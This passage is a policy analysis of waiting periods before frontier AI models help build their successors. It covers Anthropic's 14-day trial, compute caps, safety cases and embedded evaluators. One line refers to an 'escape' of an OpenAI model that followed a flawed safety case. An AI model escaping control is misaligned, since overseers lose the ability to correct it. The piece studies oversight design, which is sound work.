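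So far, outside testers have usually had less than the 20 days in the EU's code. Companies may still have followed the code by relying on longer tests by their own staff.

### Fourteen days alone, sixty together

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks the law should make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic waits 14. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), interprets the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei said he accepted a short wait because even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. He also said Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

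Anthropic could lose its lead by waiting longer. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout AI's rapid improvement would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and its rival didn't wait, the 14-day wait would use up about a third of that lead and the longer wait all of it. This comparison is rough, since a rival may depend on ideas from the leading company.

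The toy model of testing time gives a similar result. If most of what a company loses by waiting goes to a rival, a rule that makes the rival wait too can raise the company's best testing time from 14 days to 46. The 14 days match Anthropic's trial only by coincidence. The model shows why a company might sincerely support a rule that it won't follow alone.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this unacceptable, arguing that a company at risk of destroying the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. This argument would be strong if waiting made Anthropic's own models safer without making its rivals more reckless. Anthropic usually replies that a company that falls behind loses its influence over the others.

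Amodei recommended a 60-day wait for everyone but chose 14 days for his own company, Anthropic. The gap is unusually direct evidence of what competition does to a company's decisions. It isn't a distorted estimate, because he published both numbers and doesn't claim that 14 days is enough. An experiment might start small for other reasons, such as finding out how the wait disrupts research. If OpenAI and Google adopted 60 days and Anthropic stayed at 14, competition would no longer be a good explanation for the gap.

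A national law also leaves foreign companies free to continue. But Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and would keep this advantage if research slowed. Parrack also considers ways this could fail, including China pooling its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, and export controls collapsing.

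Slowing American companies might slow Chinese ones too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. These are good reasons to think a wait of two or three months is acceptable, but they are less convincing for a wait of several years, which would give China time to build more computing capacity.

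Shared rules could also protect the companies already ahead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company winning the race propose how to govern it. If every company waits 60 days, the leader keeps its lead. Audits and risk assessments also cost a small company a larger share of its budget. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small developers but not a new company that catches up. Regulators could reduce the problem by setting the waiting periods themselves and paying for some of the testing.

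### How much time a wait buys

Amodei has compared a waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much a waiting period would slow AI, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up as AI gets better at it. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126.

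The delay is longer than a single wait because every new generation has to wait. But it is shorter than all the waits added together, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström multiplies six generations by 14 days and gets 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure, but this simpler calculation assumes no progress while each model waits.

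Longer waits bring diminishing returns. The first 14 days of waiting add about 2.6 days of delay each, and the next 46 add about 1.9 each. At the second rate, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of about six months. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposal wouldn't delay superintelligence for as long as he wants.

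These figures depend on the model's assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a research result has real value. This moved the expected arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. An assumption that shifts the date by 20 months can easily change the effect of a 60-day wait. Lifland also warns that the estimates are medians of wide ranges and rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model.

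A limit on computing might provide more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping the share of computing that companies use for capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the rapid improvement by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would have more of its effect later.

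The wait matters more to someone testing a particular model than the date of superintelligence does. A sixty-day wait gives testers about 43 working days with each new generation before it starts helping to build the next, whether or not the whole process ends four months later.

### Waiting without working

The wait helps only if testers use it. Anthropic's 14 days will pass whether or not anyone runs a test, because the trial restricts what researchers do with a model but doesn't specify what safety work must be done. annawang's rule requires testing but measures it in days, so one tester working for ten days would satisfy it as well as fifty would.

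Giving safety work more resources may help more than giving it more time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety research early on lowers a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% probability to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

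Gan's starting probabilities and values for the benefits of safety research are assumptions, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Gan also assumes that safety research needs computing power most. This is reasonable for automated searches for weaknesses, but not for redesigning tests one round at a time. A company that moved computing power to safety but still allowed only three days of testing would leave much of the redesign work undone.

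Even a rule about waiting requires someone to monitor computing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could otherwise use a new model for forbidden research on unmonitored chips. Under Lifland's proposal, companies would regularly report how much computing they use for capability research, safety research and customers, and independent auditors would check the reports. The reports could also show whether safety work increased during a wait, but not whether it was any good.

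### Gates that open when the work is finished

Condition-based rules avoid the problem of choosing a number, because a company has to wait until it has met a requirement, however long that takes. Anthropic's hold on general releases is a voluntary example, due to end when the misuse classifiers have improved. Amodei's proposed law includes a broader version that would block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

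A company can be required to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough for its next use. A reviewer decides whether the evidence supports each step of the argument. If the argument depends on an unfinished test, the company can't put the model to that use until the test is done. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which no longer gains by cutting the testing short.

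A safety case can rest on a false assumption, as OpenAI's did before the September escape, and a reviewer in a hurry may not notice. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed judgements, so he prefers limits on computing to rules that depend on safety cases, though he supports giving governments the power to block a model.

Calendar rules are easier to enforce, because an auditor can check them without knowing anything about biology or hacking. But they require the same wait for a model that needs 10 days of testing as for one that needs 40. A rule could combine the two approaches by making a company wait until both the minimum period and the required work are over. With a 20-day minimum, a model that needed 30 days of testing would wait 30, and one that needed 10 would wait 20. annawang would limit the wasted time by exempting models that are not substantially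 more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and would penalize companies that wrongly claim the exemption.

Some rules can also increase the pressure on testers. *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. This would stop a company from withholding a model as too dangerous for customers while using it to build the next one. But releasing a model would then speed up the company's research as well as bring in sales, so executives would have two reasons to want the safety tests finished quickly.

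### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators embedded in an AI company can monitor how it uses a model internally and read the testing plan before anyone shortens it. Amodei wants the law to give them roughly the same access as employees, so that they can judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. Parekh compares this to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the banks they oversee.

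Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, for instance, it thought less of the company's monitoring after seeing examples that were missing from the public version.

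Embedded evaluators have also published commercially important findings. Anthropic agreed to METR's assessments in October 2026, and in November METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Rivals and regulators can use that information, so Anthropic evidently did not restrict METR to harmless topics.

Access similar to an employee's still has limits. For now, companies grant it voluntarily, and Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI lasts only four months. A company can decline to renew an evaluator's access if the evaluator has embarrassed it. Confidentiality agreements can also keep evaluators from publishing their findings. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may start to share the staff's priorities. And a few outsiders can't follow every experiment at a company with thousands of employees.

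These evaluators also cannot stop a launch. Amodei's proposal would leave that power with the government, which would need to hear from the evaluators in time to act. A law could require embedded evaluators to keep the testers' first estimate and the original list of tests. Before launch, they would have to tell the regulator how many days the testers had asked for, how many they got and which tests the company had dropped. This would not require them to publish anything about how the model works.
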